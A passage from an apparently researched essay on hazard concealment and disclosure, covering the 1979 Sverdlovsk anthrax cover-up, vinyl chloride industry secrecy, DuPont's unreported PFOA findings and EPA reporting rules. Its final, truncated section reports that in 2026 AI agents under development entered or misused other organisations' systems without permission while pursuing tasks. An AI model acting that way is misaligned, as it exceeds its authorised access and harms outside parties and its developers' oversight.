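| Compound 32, the army base next door: six residents (one part-time) and five reservists on a course | 11 | about 10,000 residents |
| Ceramics factory workers | 18 | about 1,500 in the daytime |
| Everyone else, mostly people who lived or worked nearby | about 40 | not known |

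Only six of the 77 people counted had a known link to Compound 19, and the five who lived there may have been relatives of staff. The count is least reliable for Compound 19 because the team interviewed people in Compound 32 but not there, so staff who fell ill and recovered could be missing. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian general, said nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived there.

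It is not clear whether the site's staff were vaccinated. In November 1992 Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who led the investigation, listed staff immunisation among his open questions. The list is in a file with a letter from the Sverdlovsk pathologists Abramova and Grinberg (1992). The 1994 paper by Meselson's team does not answer the vaccination question.

Sverdlovsk is therefore a poor example of a hazard that a producer first sees in its own staff. The leak came from a producer's site, but most of the victims were neighbours, and city doctors saw the first patients. Sverdlovsk is a much better example of concealment, because it ended with false statements and missing files, the last step on the scale set out earlier.

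### A treaty breach to hide

The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and producing germ weapons but allows research on vaccines and other defences. It ran a secret weapons programme anyway. If officials had admitted that airborne anthrax had escaped from a military site, other governments would have asked what the military was doing with it.

Viktor Romanenko, who worked for the city's epidemiological service, described the motive in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. He said officials understood they had to avoid any talk of biological weapons, and "the task was to defend the honor of the country."

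Secrecy also let the programme continue. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and later Russia's president, said that the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had the production facilities closed after the outbreak. Yeltsin believed they had closed, but the military had moved the laboratories to another region. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

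### Bad meat, and measures to match

Faina Abramova, a pathologist, performed an autopsy on 10 April that pointed to anthrax, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day. By then a regional commission that included Pyotr Burgasov, the Soviet deputy health minister, had taken charge. Officials blamed infected meat, and much of what the city did next fit that explanation. Police stopped vehicles coming from the south and burned any uninspected meat. Medical teams disinfected patients' kitchens and took samples of their food. Newspapers, radio and posters warned against buying from private sellers, and a Soviet legal journal later reported that two people had been sentenced for selling meat from sick animals.

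*The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) preserves one leaflet, dated 18 April and printed in 20,000 copies. The leaflet mentions a lung form of anthrax, but all its advice is about animals, meat and milk.

Other measures made little sense if meat was the cause. Fire brigades washed the outsides of buildings and the trees, and workers laid asphalt on several dirt streets. Romanenko said he and his colleagues knew at once from the pattern of cases that the source was airborne. "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," he said of the official explanation. They still spent months seizing and testing meat.

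The story was plausible because parts of it were true. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that April. Some of the meat may well have been infected. But the claim that the animals had infected the people was false, because both had breathed the same spores.

### Files, signatures and phone calls

KGB officers confiscated the hospital and public health records of the epidemic. Raisa Smirnova, a ceramics worker, survived after a week unconscious. She could not go home until she signed a document forbidding her to talk about it for 25 years. When a New York Times correspondent called the local evening paper, its editor told the staff to stop answering long-distance calls.

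In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Sergei Borisov, the professor arranging Meselson's visit, warned him that people in the city still felt bound by the bans of 1979. Borisov asked for written permission from Moscow because local officials would be reluctant to help without it.

Confiscated records, unlike burned ones, can be recovered. The government's list of 68 dead, which later gave investigators their starting point, came from the KGB's files. But for 13 years nobody outside the state could compare the official story with the patients' addresses, workplaces and autopsies.

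### The account given abroad

Rumours of a germ accident reached a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979. In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that an accident had occurred at the military site and had involved more of the agent than any peaceful purpose would need. In a partial dissent, the State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

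When American diplomats asked for an explanation that month, the Soviet government blamed infected meat. A medical article published in Moscow in May 1980 gave the same cause but did not mention how many people had fallen ill or that anyone had died.

In 1980 the CIA asked Meselson, who had campaigned for years against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical because the sources were mostly second-hand and an American professor who had lived in the city from mid-April had noticed nothing unusual. He also had good reason to distrust the intelligence agencies, which soon accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Meselson helped to show that the samples were bee droppings.

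In August 1986 Meselson finally obtained a meeting in Moscow with Burgasov and three other physicians who had worked on the outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their story. They said that a plant at Aramil, 15 km from the city, had made a 29-ton batch of animal feed from slaughterhouse waste. Its staff had not checked the pressure of the sterilising equipment and had moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows. The feed went on sale on 25 March, livestock began to fall ill four days later, and their owners sold the meat privately. The physicians said that 79 people had caught intestinal anthrax and 17 the skin form, and that nobody had inhaled it.

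Burgasov and two colleagues repeated this account to more than 200 scientists and officials in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1988. Admitting to incompetence at a feed plant probably made them more believable. Meselson wrote that September that the story was "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and that the American version needed an objective review. The Nobel prizewinner Joshua Lederberg had also visited Moscow in 1986 and returned thinking the Soviet account was very likely true.

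The physicians had controlled what their visitors saw. In 1986, Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist, projected 14 colour autopsy photographs and gave Meselson one when he asked for it. The photographs showed bleeding in the intestines, and there is no reason to think they were fake. Most of the victims did have this bleeding, because the infection had reached the gut through the blood. But Meselson could not see what the other autopsies showed, and he had no list of the victims' names or workplaces to check.

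In his 1986 memo, he wrote that lymph nodes around the lungs as well as the intestines were black and dead, but in his 1988 article he mentioned only the nodes that drain the intestines. He may have been following a revised Soviet account, or he may have missed the significance of the damage in the chest, which turned out to be the best evidence in the bodies.

American intelligence officers interpreted the same figures more accurately. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, pointed out that two-thirds of the patients were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Because families share meals, this pattern looked more like an accident that had exposed people at work than like contaminated meat. The physicians explained the pattern by saying that families saved scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest labour.

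But the American account also contained serious errors. A Pentagon text attached to Einsel's memo said that as much as 10 kg of spores had escaped, probably in an explosion, and relayed reports of 1,000 or more cases. A scientist who doubted some of these claims would understandably suspect the rest.

The length of the outbreak confused both the Americans and the Soviets. New cases appeared over six weeks, but doctors thought inhaled anthrax took only a few days to develop. The Americans supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the cloud, while the Soviets attributed the whole outbreak to infected meat. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had already shown that spores could stay in the lungs for weeks before causing disease.

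Meselson kept asking to visit the city, and when he could finally investigate, he published evidence that contradicted his earlier view. He has since said that a person can "concoct a completely crazy story and make it plausible" by the way they design it.

### What the false cause cost

Secrecy almost certainly delayed the diagnosis. According to a Los Angeles Times report carried by Dawn, the military did not notify civilian authorities, and hospital officials were told only to expect some kind of infectious disease. Surgeons operated on the first two patients for a suspected blocked intestine. By the end of 11 April, the day the laboratory confirmed anthrax, at least 21 people had died.

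At least 27 more people who later died had not yet fallen ill, according to the dates in Meselson and colleagues' table. They had spores in their lungs and could in principle have taken antibiotics before their first symptoms. The medical teams did hand out the antibiotic tetracycline, but to patients' households, which was sensible if the danger was a shared meal. By the physicians' own account, though, no household had a second case. The people most at risk were those who had worked or lived under the same cloud, and the 1994 paper describes no similar distribution to the ceramics workers.

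The city could probably have managed one. About 7,000 people lived in the area of greatest risk between the army base and the factory, and from mid-April clinics vaccinated roughly 47,000 people in the wider district. Some of those vaccinated must have already inhaled spores, although the Moscow physicians thought the vaccine took 12 to 14 days to work.

It is impossible to say how many lives the truth would have saved. Doctors who expected the disease to appear within about a week might have stopped the tablets too early. The false cause probably made little difference to people already in hospital, because inhaled and swallowed anthrax produce similar symptoms and the staff treated severe cases intensively with antibiotics, antiserum and artificial respiration. In the 1994 table, six of the ten people who fell ill in May survived, a far higher proportion than in April. The difference may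 reflect which files the team found rather than better treatment, because the only full case histories it obtained for survivors were from May.

The clean-up is a less convincing cause of further deaths. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* (2020) says that hosing down roofs and trees stirred up settled spores and spread them further. Meselson and colleagues argue that settled spores do not easily get back into the air, and that few if any people caught the disease this way.

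### Tissue, graves and a weather record

That evening, Abramova told a younger colleague, Lev Grinberg, about her first anthrax diagnosis, according to an extract from *The Dead Hand* on AbeBooks. He could not think where anthrax in Sverdlovsk might have come from. The next day he saw the bodies of three women with the same bleeding in their lungs and lymph nodes. When the KGB took the hospital records, the two pathologists kept their notes and preserved tissue from 42 victims.

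With two colleagues they published the results in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993). According to Meselson's summary in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), the main finding was that all 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, where inhaled spores first go, while only nine had it in the nodes of the gut. Thirty-nine also had bleeding in the gut wall itself, which Nikiforov's photographs had shown, but the infection had mostly reached the gut wall through the blood. The pathology paper's main weakness was the lack of a comparable published study of people known to have eaten infected meat. Olga Yampolskaya, a co-author, had treated patients in 1979 and had interpreted for Meselson in Moscow when he heard the meat story.

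Yeltsin told President George Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak had come from an accident at a germ warfare site. In an interview published that May, he said the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". This was important politically, but as evidence it was secondhand and lacked detail. The head of his own committee on biological weapons still doubted it.

The Meselson team's map provided independent proof. In 1992 and 1993 the team copied names from gravestones, collected hospital lists, and interviewed the families and friends of 43 of the dead. Under the direction of the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, the interviewers asked where each person had been in early April. The team had both home and workplace locations for 66 patients. It mapped most workers at their jobs, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. Sixty of the 66 fell in a strip about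 4 km long from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

Five reservists helped the team date the exposure. They lived and worked elsewhere, but attended a course at Compound 32 that began at 8.30 am on Monday 2 April, and went home every night. They must have breathed the spores in the daytime, on or after that date. The team got the airport's wind readings from an archive in Colorado, beyond the KGB's reach. On 2 April the wind blew along the strip from 4 am until 7 pm. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of readings showed wind from that direction.

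The livestock deaths that had supported the meat story became evidence against it, because the animals had died in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 km from the site. Burgasov himself supplied documents about these deaths. Some mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, which would be too early for the cloud to be the cause, but the first deaths with a documented anthrax diagnosis came on 5 April.

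A cloud widens as it drifts, so it gives each person a smaller dose but reaches more people. In the team's model, the dose at the centre of the cloud fell 40-fold between 300 metres and 3 km, while the total dose across its width fell only fourfold. This counters one objection, that a leak should have killed far more people close to the source.

### Strain, quantity and filter

Some people suspected that Soviet scientists had made the bacteria deadlier than normal. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, disproving this took 37 years. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, placed one victim's strain in a known family. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered nearly the whole genome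 from two victims' tissue and compared it with 193 other strains. Its closest relatives were two vaccine strains, one of them Russian. The 2016 team found no inserted genes and no sign that anyone had bred the strain to resist antibiotics. They suggest that the weapons programme chose a dangerous natural strain and changed it as little as possible. The genome alone cannot show what the site was making, because a vaccine laboratory might keep the same strain.

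Estimates of how much anthrax escaped range from a few milligrams to pounds. Meselson and colleagues estimated the release from deaths in a workshop at the ceramics factory, 2.8 km from the source, where about 2 per cent of the workers died. If a dose of 8,000 spores kills half the people who inhale it, and people vary in susceptibility as much as monkeys did in one large experiment, a dose of nine spores would kill 2 per cent, and the whole release would have weighed a few milligrams. If the dose that kills half is 45,000 spores and everyone is equally susceptible, it would take about 1,300 spores each to kill 2 per cent, and the release would have weighed nearly a gram. William Patrick, who had worked on American germ weapons, said that he and other experts "hooted" at these numbers, and US intelligence analysts believed that pounds of spores had escaped.

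The dispute matters because a research laboratory could plausibly lose a gram of spores, while a release of kilograms would mean the site was a production plant. In *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, Wade (1994) asked why the Soviet Union would have lied so elaborately about a mere research accident. The quantity may not settle whether the site was a laboratory or a plant, since a large plant can have a small leak. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ weapons programme, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Yevstigneyev said that in 1979 it had only a few ampoules for testing vaccines, although he admitted that its workshop had earlier built copies of American germ bombs.

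The usual explanation for the leak is a missing air filter. In the version Alibek heard, one shift removed a clogged filter and left a note asking for a new one, but the next shift missed the note and ran the plant without a filter for several hours. A retired counterintelligence officer gave a journalist much the same account for a 1992 documentary, citing telephone calls his service had intercepted. The two accounts support each other, but both men may have been repeating one story from inside the service. No document from Compound 19 has confirmed it.

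Russia's defence establishment went back to denying that the site was responsible. In 1998 Yevstigneyev said that sabotage meant to discredit the institute had scored highest in a computer analysis. He also argued that foreign experts had found four different strains in the victims, which a single release could not explain. Earlier tests had found mixed results in some tissue, and Sahl and colleagues could not rule out a mixture. But four strains, if confirmed, would also contradict the evidence for the meat story, which the physicians who toured America in 1988 had based on finding the same strain in the feed, the meat and the patients.

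## Vinyl chloride and PFOA: one producer that reported and one that did not

In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich told the American government about a cluster of deaths that officials had not noticed. The men who died had worked in Louisville, Kentucky, where Goodrich turned vinyl chloride gas into PVC, the plastic in pipes, records and food packaging. No producer in the earlier cases is known to have made a similar report.

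The reaction took place in large vats, and some of the plastic stuck to the walls. Until the late 1960s, producers usually cleaned a vat by sending a man inside to chip the plastic off. The plastic trapped gas, sometimes enough to knock him out. Managers told the men that the gas was harmless unless they lost consciousness, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress' *Greed and deceit define the history of vinyl chloride* (2025).

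### Thirty-four days

On 19 December 1973, a 58-year-old worker at Goodrich's Louisville plant died, and the autopsy found angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels. Maurice Johnson, Goodrich's director of environmental health, learned of the case that month. *Chemical scare spurs new work hazard search* (Business Insurance, 1974) quotes him as saying that a review of medical records then found two more employees who had apparently died of the same cancer, in September 1971 and March 1973. John Creech, the plant's doctor, linked the disease to work at the plant.

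On 22 January, 34 days after the last death, Goodrich reported the deaths to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency less than three years old, and it issued a press release the next day. Federal experts reached the plant within 48 hours. The Chemical & Engineering News article *Cancer Deaths Among PVC Workers Cause Concern* called this the first time any company had alerted NIOSH to a serious health problem.

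By 9 February doctors had added a fourth death, from January 1968. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974) gives figures of about 270 people in the PVC section and about 25 cases a year in the whole country. At the national rate, a group of 270 people would have one case roughly every 30,000 years, but this section had four in just over six years. Counting former employees and adjusting for a possibly higher rate among middle-aged men would not come close to explaining the difference.

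The total soon rose again, to seven cases, which Falk, Creech and colleagues (1974) reported in *Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant*. Death records showed that one man's autopsy had found the tumour in April 1964, and screening found it in two living workers, one of whom felt well. The notification lag was about a month, but the detection lag, counted from that first autopsy, was almost ten years. Much of the delay looks like honest ignorance, because doctors had diagnosed cirrhosis in two of the first four men, and only the autopsy revealed the cancer.

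Accounts differ on who first noticed the cluster. The University of Louisville's *UofL experts at the forefront of vinyl chloride health issues research* credits local surgeons, who approached the plant's managers. This account and the usual one could both be right, since hospital doctors treated the patients and Creech knew where they worked. Business Insurance reports that Goodrich began blood tests on its 271 vinyl chloride workers in September 1973, three months before the death that supposedly set off the inquiry. The company may already have had a reason to worry about their livers.

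### From 500 parts per million to one

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets legal exposure limits for American workplaces, held a hearing 24 days after Goodrich's report. The limits below are in parts of vinyl chloride per million parts of air (ppm).

| Date | Level | Who set or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 500 ppm | The Manufacturing Chemists Association, the industry's trade body |
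| 1961 | 50 ppm | Toxicologists at Dow Chemical, as a recommendation |
| 1971 | 200 ppm | A voluntary body of industrial hygienists |
| Early 1974 | 200 ppm | Kentucky |
| April 1974 | 50 ppm | OSHA |
| April 1975 | 1 ppm | OSHA |

The federal limit stayed at 500 ppm until 1974 because OSHA had first adopted the hygienists' 1968 figures. OSHA lowered it below 50 ppm after experiments showed that animals developed tumours at that level too.

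The industry sued to stop the final limit and lost. According to *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, the industry had forecast costs of up to $90 billion and the loss of 2 million jobs, but an analysis in 2000 put the actual cost at $278 million, less than a three-hundredth of that. One manufacturer developed a closed process that kept nearly all the gas away from workers, patented it and licensed it to competitors at a profit. Producers decide whether to disclose a hazard based on what they think disclosure will cost, and here the industry's estimate, if it believed it, was far too high.

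Goodrich's announcement also led other producers to check their own records. By May 1974 doctors had identified three deaths from the same cancer at a Goodyear plant in Niagara Falls and one at Union Carbide in West Virginia (*New materials--and perhaps some old ones--harbor new dangers*, Medical World News, 1974). British officials decided within weeks to warn every worker who handled the gas.

### Why Goodrich spoke

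Angiosarcoma was so rare that the cases were hard to explain away, unlike lung cancer in asbestos workers, which a company could blame on chance or cigarettes. The disease had two known causes, arsenic and thorium dioxide, and none of the first four men had a history of contact with either.

Too many people also knew about the cases for the company to rely on secrecy. Hospital doctors had treated the men, and pathologists had examined their tissue. NIOSH had the right to enter any plant for research, and a year earlier it had formally asked the industry for everything it knew about the hazards of vinyl chloride. Concealment was therefore likely to be exposed, probably soon, and under the earlier formula those are the conditions in which a producer gains least from silence.

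Disclosure may also have looked fairly cheap to Goodrich. The company quickly announced that it would treat the deaths as covered by Kentucky's workers' compensation law, which spared the families an argument over the cause and steered them away from a lawsuit.

Soffritti and colleagues call it "evident" that results from animal experiments in Italy influenced Goodrich's decision. They cite no document to support this, but it is plausible because the company had known about the experiments for more than a year. Goodrich may also have acted out of conscience. Creech had already seen the company keep one disease quiet, but this time it acted on his warning.

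### Fifteen years of private warnings

In May 1959 V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow, wrote to a colleague at Goodrich that breathing 500 ppm of vinyl chloride through a working week would cause "appreciable injury". Rowe asked Goodrich to keep his opinion in confidence but to use it as the company saw fit in its own operations, according to the letter as quoted in *Vinyl Chloride*, an article on data that the industry suppressed. Goodrich could therefore have cut its workers' exposure without breaking his confidence. Dow published its animal results two years later.

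Creech found the first disease in 1964, when he examined four workers whose finger bones were dissolving. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another of its plants to look for more cases "as quietly as possible". The company also consulted Robert Kehoe, who had been Ethyl's medical director in the leaded petrol case, and he called the condition an entirely new occupational disease. At a private meeting in June 1966, company doctors learned that the disease affected 1 per cent of PVC workers and 6 per cent of those who cleaned the vats.

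Goodrich's researchers prepared a paper on 31 cases in 1967. Creech later testified that a draft had named vinyl chloride as the cause and that the final version left this out. In 1969, University of Michigan researchers paid by the trade association advised keeping the gas below 50 ppm. The association's health committee voted seven to three against accepting their report, then approved a version that said the cause was unknown.

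The workers did get some protection. Falk and colleagues write that high-pressure hoses largely replaced hand cleaning from the late 1960s, mainly to prevent the bone disease. PBS's *Chemical Industry Continues to Try Hiding the Facts From the Public*, a rebuttal of the industry's claims, contradicts this, stating that the industry changed nothing until OSHA forced it to. Two of the Falk paper's five authors worked for Goodrich, but the others were government scientists who had studied the plant. The hoses would have protected workers who didn't know their purpose, but those workers would not have known to have their hands examined.

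### The rats in Bologna

The secret about cancer was more serious. In 1970 an Italian doctor, P. L. Viola, announced that rats had developed tumours after breathing vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm. A manufacturer could reasonably object that this was 60 times the legal limit for workers. A group of European producers then had Cesare Maltoni, who directed a cancer institute in Bologna, test much lower doses. He found cancers of the liver and kidney at 250 ppm, half the limit.

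In October 1972, American companies signed agreements to keep his results confidential unless the Europeans agreed to their release. Goodrich was one of them, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress. When the two sides met in Washington that November, D. M. Elliott of the British company ICI would not discuss the work until everyone had cleared their notepaper off the tables.

PBS quotes what the companies and their association wrote in the few months after NIOSH's request for information arrived in January 1973. In March, an association staff member mentioned a "moral obligation" not to withhold significant information from the government. Participants in a meeting on 21 May decided not to volunteer any reference to the European project. Ten days later, a company official warned that a record of this kind could look like "evidence of an illegal conspiracy" if the information never reached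 the public or the government.

On 17 July, representatives of Dow, Ethyl, Union Carbide and the association met NIOSH and told it about Viola's rat experiments but not Maltoni's. Three days later, Best (1973) told the companies in a confidential letter from the association, *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*, that the presentation had been "well received and appreciated".

This was concealment by any reasonable definition, because the companies knew of an important result that NIOSH had asked for and had decided beforehand not to mention it. They gave NIOSH true information but left out the half that applied to real workplaces. Goodrich is not on the list of attendees, although it was bound by the same agreement. It reported the Louisville deaths 189 days later, and until then workers could legally breathe twice the dose that had given Maltoni's animals cancer.

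The secrecy was not complete. Maltoni presented early results at a symposium in Bologna in April 1973, but no regulator seems to have noticed. That summer Dow warned its American vinyl workers of a "potential problem", but according to Chemical & Engineering News, the warning was based on tumours at 30,000 ppm. A worker who heard only that figure could easily have concluded that he was safe.

### The industry's version

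In 2001 the trade association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, claimed that the industry had played a major role in discovering the cancer and had "acted swiftly" to make its plants safe. It quoted a letter of 31 January 1974 in which Marcus Key, the head of NIOSH, praised Goodrich. It also claimed that the companies had told NIOSH about Maltoni's preliminary findings at the July meeting.

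The first claim is partly true, because Goodrich's doctors did identify the cancer in humans. The last claim is hard to believe. PBS says neither Maltoni nor angiosarcoma appears in the industry's notes of the meeting. Key wrote his letter before he knew what the companies had withheld. That August, he told a Senate subcommittee that nobody had mentioned liver cancer, and that if they had, NIOSH would have taken "an entirely different course of action".

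The industry also defended the secrecy agreement, saying that companies had to sign it to see Maltoni's data before publication. Reason's *Synthetic Chemicals and Bill Moyers* doubts this, because the European companies were financing the work and could have ordered its release. That may overstate the companies' control, since Soffritti and colleagues say most of the money came from public institutions. But even if the Americans signed to get early access, that would not excuse them for keeping quiet once a government agency had asked.

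Much of this record comes from *Deceit and Denial* (2002), by Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, the historians who also uncovered the Bureau of Mines agreements on leaded petrol. They argue that the companies systematically deceived the public for decades. Both have worked as expert witnesses for people suing the industry. The companies hired the historian Philip Scranton, who accused Markowitz and Rosner of breaching professional ethics and of writing about "the industry" when there were only individual firms. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, which sides with Markowitz and Rosner, reports that the companies' lawyers also questioned five academics who had recommended the book for publication.

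Part of the ethics charge concerned how the publisher had chosen reviewers, which has no bearing on the contents of the letters. Scranton also accused Markowitz of quoting incompletely and selectively, which would matter more, but the key documents were online, where anyone could compare them with the book. The point about individual firms is stronger. Mary Graham made it independently in *Reducing toxic risks*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, where she valued the book's histories but objected to its portrayal of industry as a deceitful monolith. Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm thirteen years before the law required it, and Goodrich reported its workers' deaths. But the companies did act together on Maltoni's results, through an association that existed partly for that purpose.

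### Seven babies at Washington Works

Goodrich had no specific legal duty to report a cluster of deaths to NIOSH. Congress created a duty to report chemical hazards in 1976, with section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty applies even if the risk is unproven, and the company is excused only if it knows the agency already has the information.

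DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont that the fetuses of rats dosed with the chemical had eye defects. DuPont moved women out of the Teflon area and looked into recent pregnancies among its staff. Two of seven babies had eye defects. Blood tests also showed that PFOA had passed from at least one worker to her unborn child.

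Seven births are very few. If about 3 babies in 100 have a major birth defect, two or more in a group of seven will have one by chance in about one in 60 such groups. Eye defects alone are much rarer, which makes the result more worrying, but later animal studies did not confirm 3M's finding in rats. DuPont could fairly have said that it had not shown PFOA to harm babies. But direct measurement had shown that the chemical passed into a foetus, and DuPont evidently thought the risk was worth acting on, because it moved women away from the chemical.

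DuPont did not send the results to the EPA. The agency learned of them about 20 years later, through the lawyer for residents near the plant. The case the EPA brought in 2004 also covered PFOA in local drinking water. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* lists DuPont's failure to disclose research on possible birth defects among the charges.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. The settlement resolved eight alleged violations without DuPont admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the 1981 results met the legal test. DuPont's general counsel, Stacey Mobley, told CBS News,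 in *DuPont Stuck With Big Teflon Fine*, that the company could have fought for several years but "wanted to get this thing behind us".

The record fine was small for a company of DuPont's size. DuPont's sales in 2005 were about $27 billion, so the fine equalled three to four hours of sales. The New York Times Magazine later put the annual profit on products made with PFOA at $1 billion. By that estimate, the fine equalled less than four days of profit on those products. Discounted at about 5 per cent a year, as in the earlier examples, $10.25 million in 2005 was worth about $3 million in 1981. A manager who had known the exact size of the fine from the start would still have had little reason to report. The lawsuits by residents cost DuPont far more than the fine.

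### The price of a late report

Many companies besides DuPont had failed to report under section 8(e). By 1991 some were telling the EPA that its penalties discouraged them from searching their own files. The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so a single study submitted a year late could in theory cost more than $9 million, and a company that searched might find dozens of unreported studies. The EPA (1991) did not accept that its rules were unclear, but it wanted the missing data, so it announced a one-time Compliance Audit Program.

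Companies that registered agreed to review their old studies and pay a fixed penalty for each one they reported late: $15,000 if it concerned effects in people and $6,000 otherwise. No company would pay more than $1 million in total. At $6,000 each, a company reached that limit with its 167th study and could submit the rest without paying more. The cap therefore gave the companies with the most to report the strongest reason to keep looking.

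The agency also tried to stop companies from leaving all their reports to the last minute. Under revised terms, the EPA (1991) would look unfavourably on extension requests from companies that had submitted nothing by 29 November. The 11,000 reports that followed support the theory of leniency set out earlier.

Under the EPA's amnesty programme, a company could have handed over a study like DuPont's for a fine of $15,000, yet the EPA did not see the 1981 results for another decade. Perhaps nobody at DuPont remembered them, or its lawyers thought they did not amount to a substantial risk. If someone did weigh whether to report, the fine can hardly have decided the matter. Reporting would have drawn attention to a profitable chemical that DuPont had since found in its neighbours' drinking water, and an EPA amnesty could not protect the company from the neighbours' lawsuits.

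### Injuries that never reach the log

Reporting under Section 8(e) depends on someone recognising a risk and deciding that it is substantial. The rules on workplace injuries require less judgement. Most American employers with more than ten staff must keep a log of injuries and illnesses, and the government surveys these logs to produce national figures, but many injuries and illnesses are never logged.

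In 1974 the standard estimate was 14,000 workplace deaths and 2 million injuries a year. Lorin Kerr, president of the American Public Health Association, told Medical World News that a federally funded report put the figures at 25,000 deaths and 20 to 25 million injuries. Others guessed 100,000 deaths. A trade union official said that one industrial state in the Midwest had recorded no cases of occupational cancer in 15 months, although its factories used several known carcinogens.

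These were rival estimates, some from people campaigning for stricter rules. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues produced better evidence in Michigan by matching the national survey against other records, including workers' compensation claims, for 1999 to 2001. They concluded in 2006 that the survey had missed between 61 and 68 per cent of work-related injuries and illnesses. Later studies elsewhere have mostly found smaller but still large gaps. Employers are not responsible for all of the shortfall, because the method may count some cases they had no duty to log and the survey did not cover the self-employed.

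A low injury rate can win contracts and keep inspectors away, so employers have reason to leave cases out. Workers also have reason to say nothing. At General Motors in the 1920s, a man who spilled tetraethyl lead on himself could lose his job. But many cases go missing without anyone hiding them. Medical World News describes a small textile mill in New England where seven of fourteen workers kept developing chest pains, fever and chills. The manager, who was ill too, asked a Harvard specialist to investigate. All seven smoked, and a stain-resistant coating was getting from their hands onto their cigarettes and giving off toxic fumes as it burned. Hospital doctors had diagnosed a heart attack in the manager and a virus in one of the women. None of these cases would have appeared in the national figures.

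### The cover-ups nobody found

The vinyl chloride agreement became public largely because of one lawsuit. Billy Baggett Jr., a lawyer in Lake Charles, Louisiana, sued 30 companies and their trade association on behalf of a chemical worker's widow. The defendants sent him hundreds of thousands of documents, apparently hoping to overwhelm him. He became so absorbed in them that he dropped his other cases, and his father had to ask a bigger firm for help. That firm sent Markowitz and Rosner to look at the documents. If Baggett had settled early, as most lawyers would have, the notes on the July meeting might still be secret. The DuPont documents and Simpson's "DUST" file came out in much the same way, so any cover-up that fully succeeded is missing from the record.

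Prompt reports are forgotten because little happens afterwards. On 16 December 1974 John Zapp, the director of DuPont's toxicology laboratory, wrote to NIOSH about chloroprene, which DuPont had used since 1931 to make synthetic rubber. The company had examined chloroprene more closely because its structure resembled that of vinyl chloride, and had found two Russian papers reporting more skin and lung cancer among workers who handled it. DuPont told its employees, alerted its customers and began its own studies. The NIOSH (1978) collection of hazard bulletins opens with this case. Few people remember it, but DuPont's silence about PFOA seven years later became the subject of a Hollywood film.

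An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 100 producers each discover a hazard, in one of two imaginary countries.

| | Country where most report | Country where most hide |
|---|---|---|
| Producers that report | 80 | 20 |
| Reports that people remember | 2 | 2 |
| Producers that hide the hazard | 20 | 80 |
| Cover-ups that come to light | 5 | 5 |

A historian in either country would find five cover-ups and two honest reports, and might conclude that about 70 per cent of producers hide what they know. The true figure is 20 per cent in one country and 80 per cent in the other. To tell the countries apart, the historian would need to know how many cover-ups stay hidden and how many honest reports people forget, and neither number can be found from the famous cases. For the same reason, the cases of lead, asbestos, Sverdlovsk, vinyl chloride and PFOA cannot show how common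 concealment is.

The 1991 audit comes closer to a fair count because companies handed over thousands of studies that no journalist or lawyer had found. But it covered only the companies that chose to register and the studies they chose to send.

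## AI developers' internal agent incidents: who was told, and when

In 2026, AI agents that developers were training, testing or using in-house entered or misused other organisations' computer systems without permission, usually while trying to finish a task. Goodrich's doctors had to piece their cancer cases together from old medical files, whereas AI developers have dated records of what their agents do. Those records show when an incident happened, sometimes to the hour. Outsiders have more difficulty finding out when the developer noticed, because they normally have to get that date from the developer.

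| Case | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party heard from the developer | When the public heard | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
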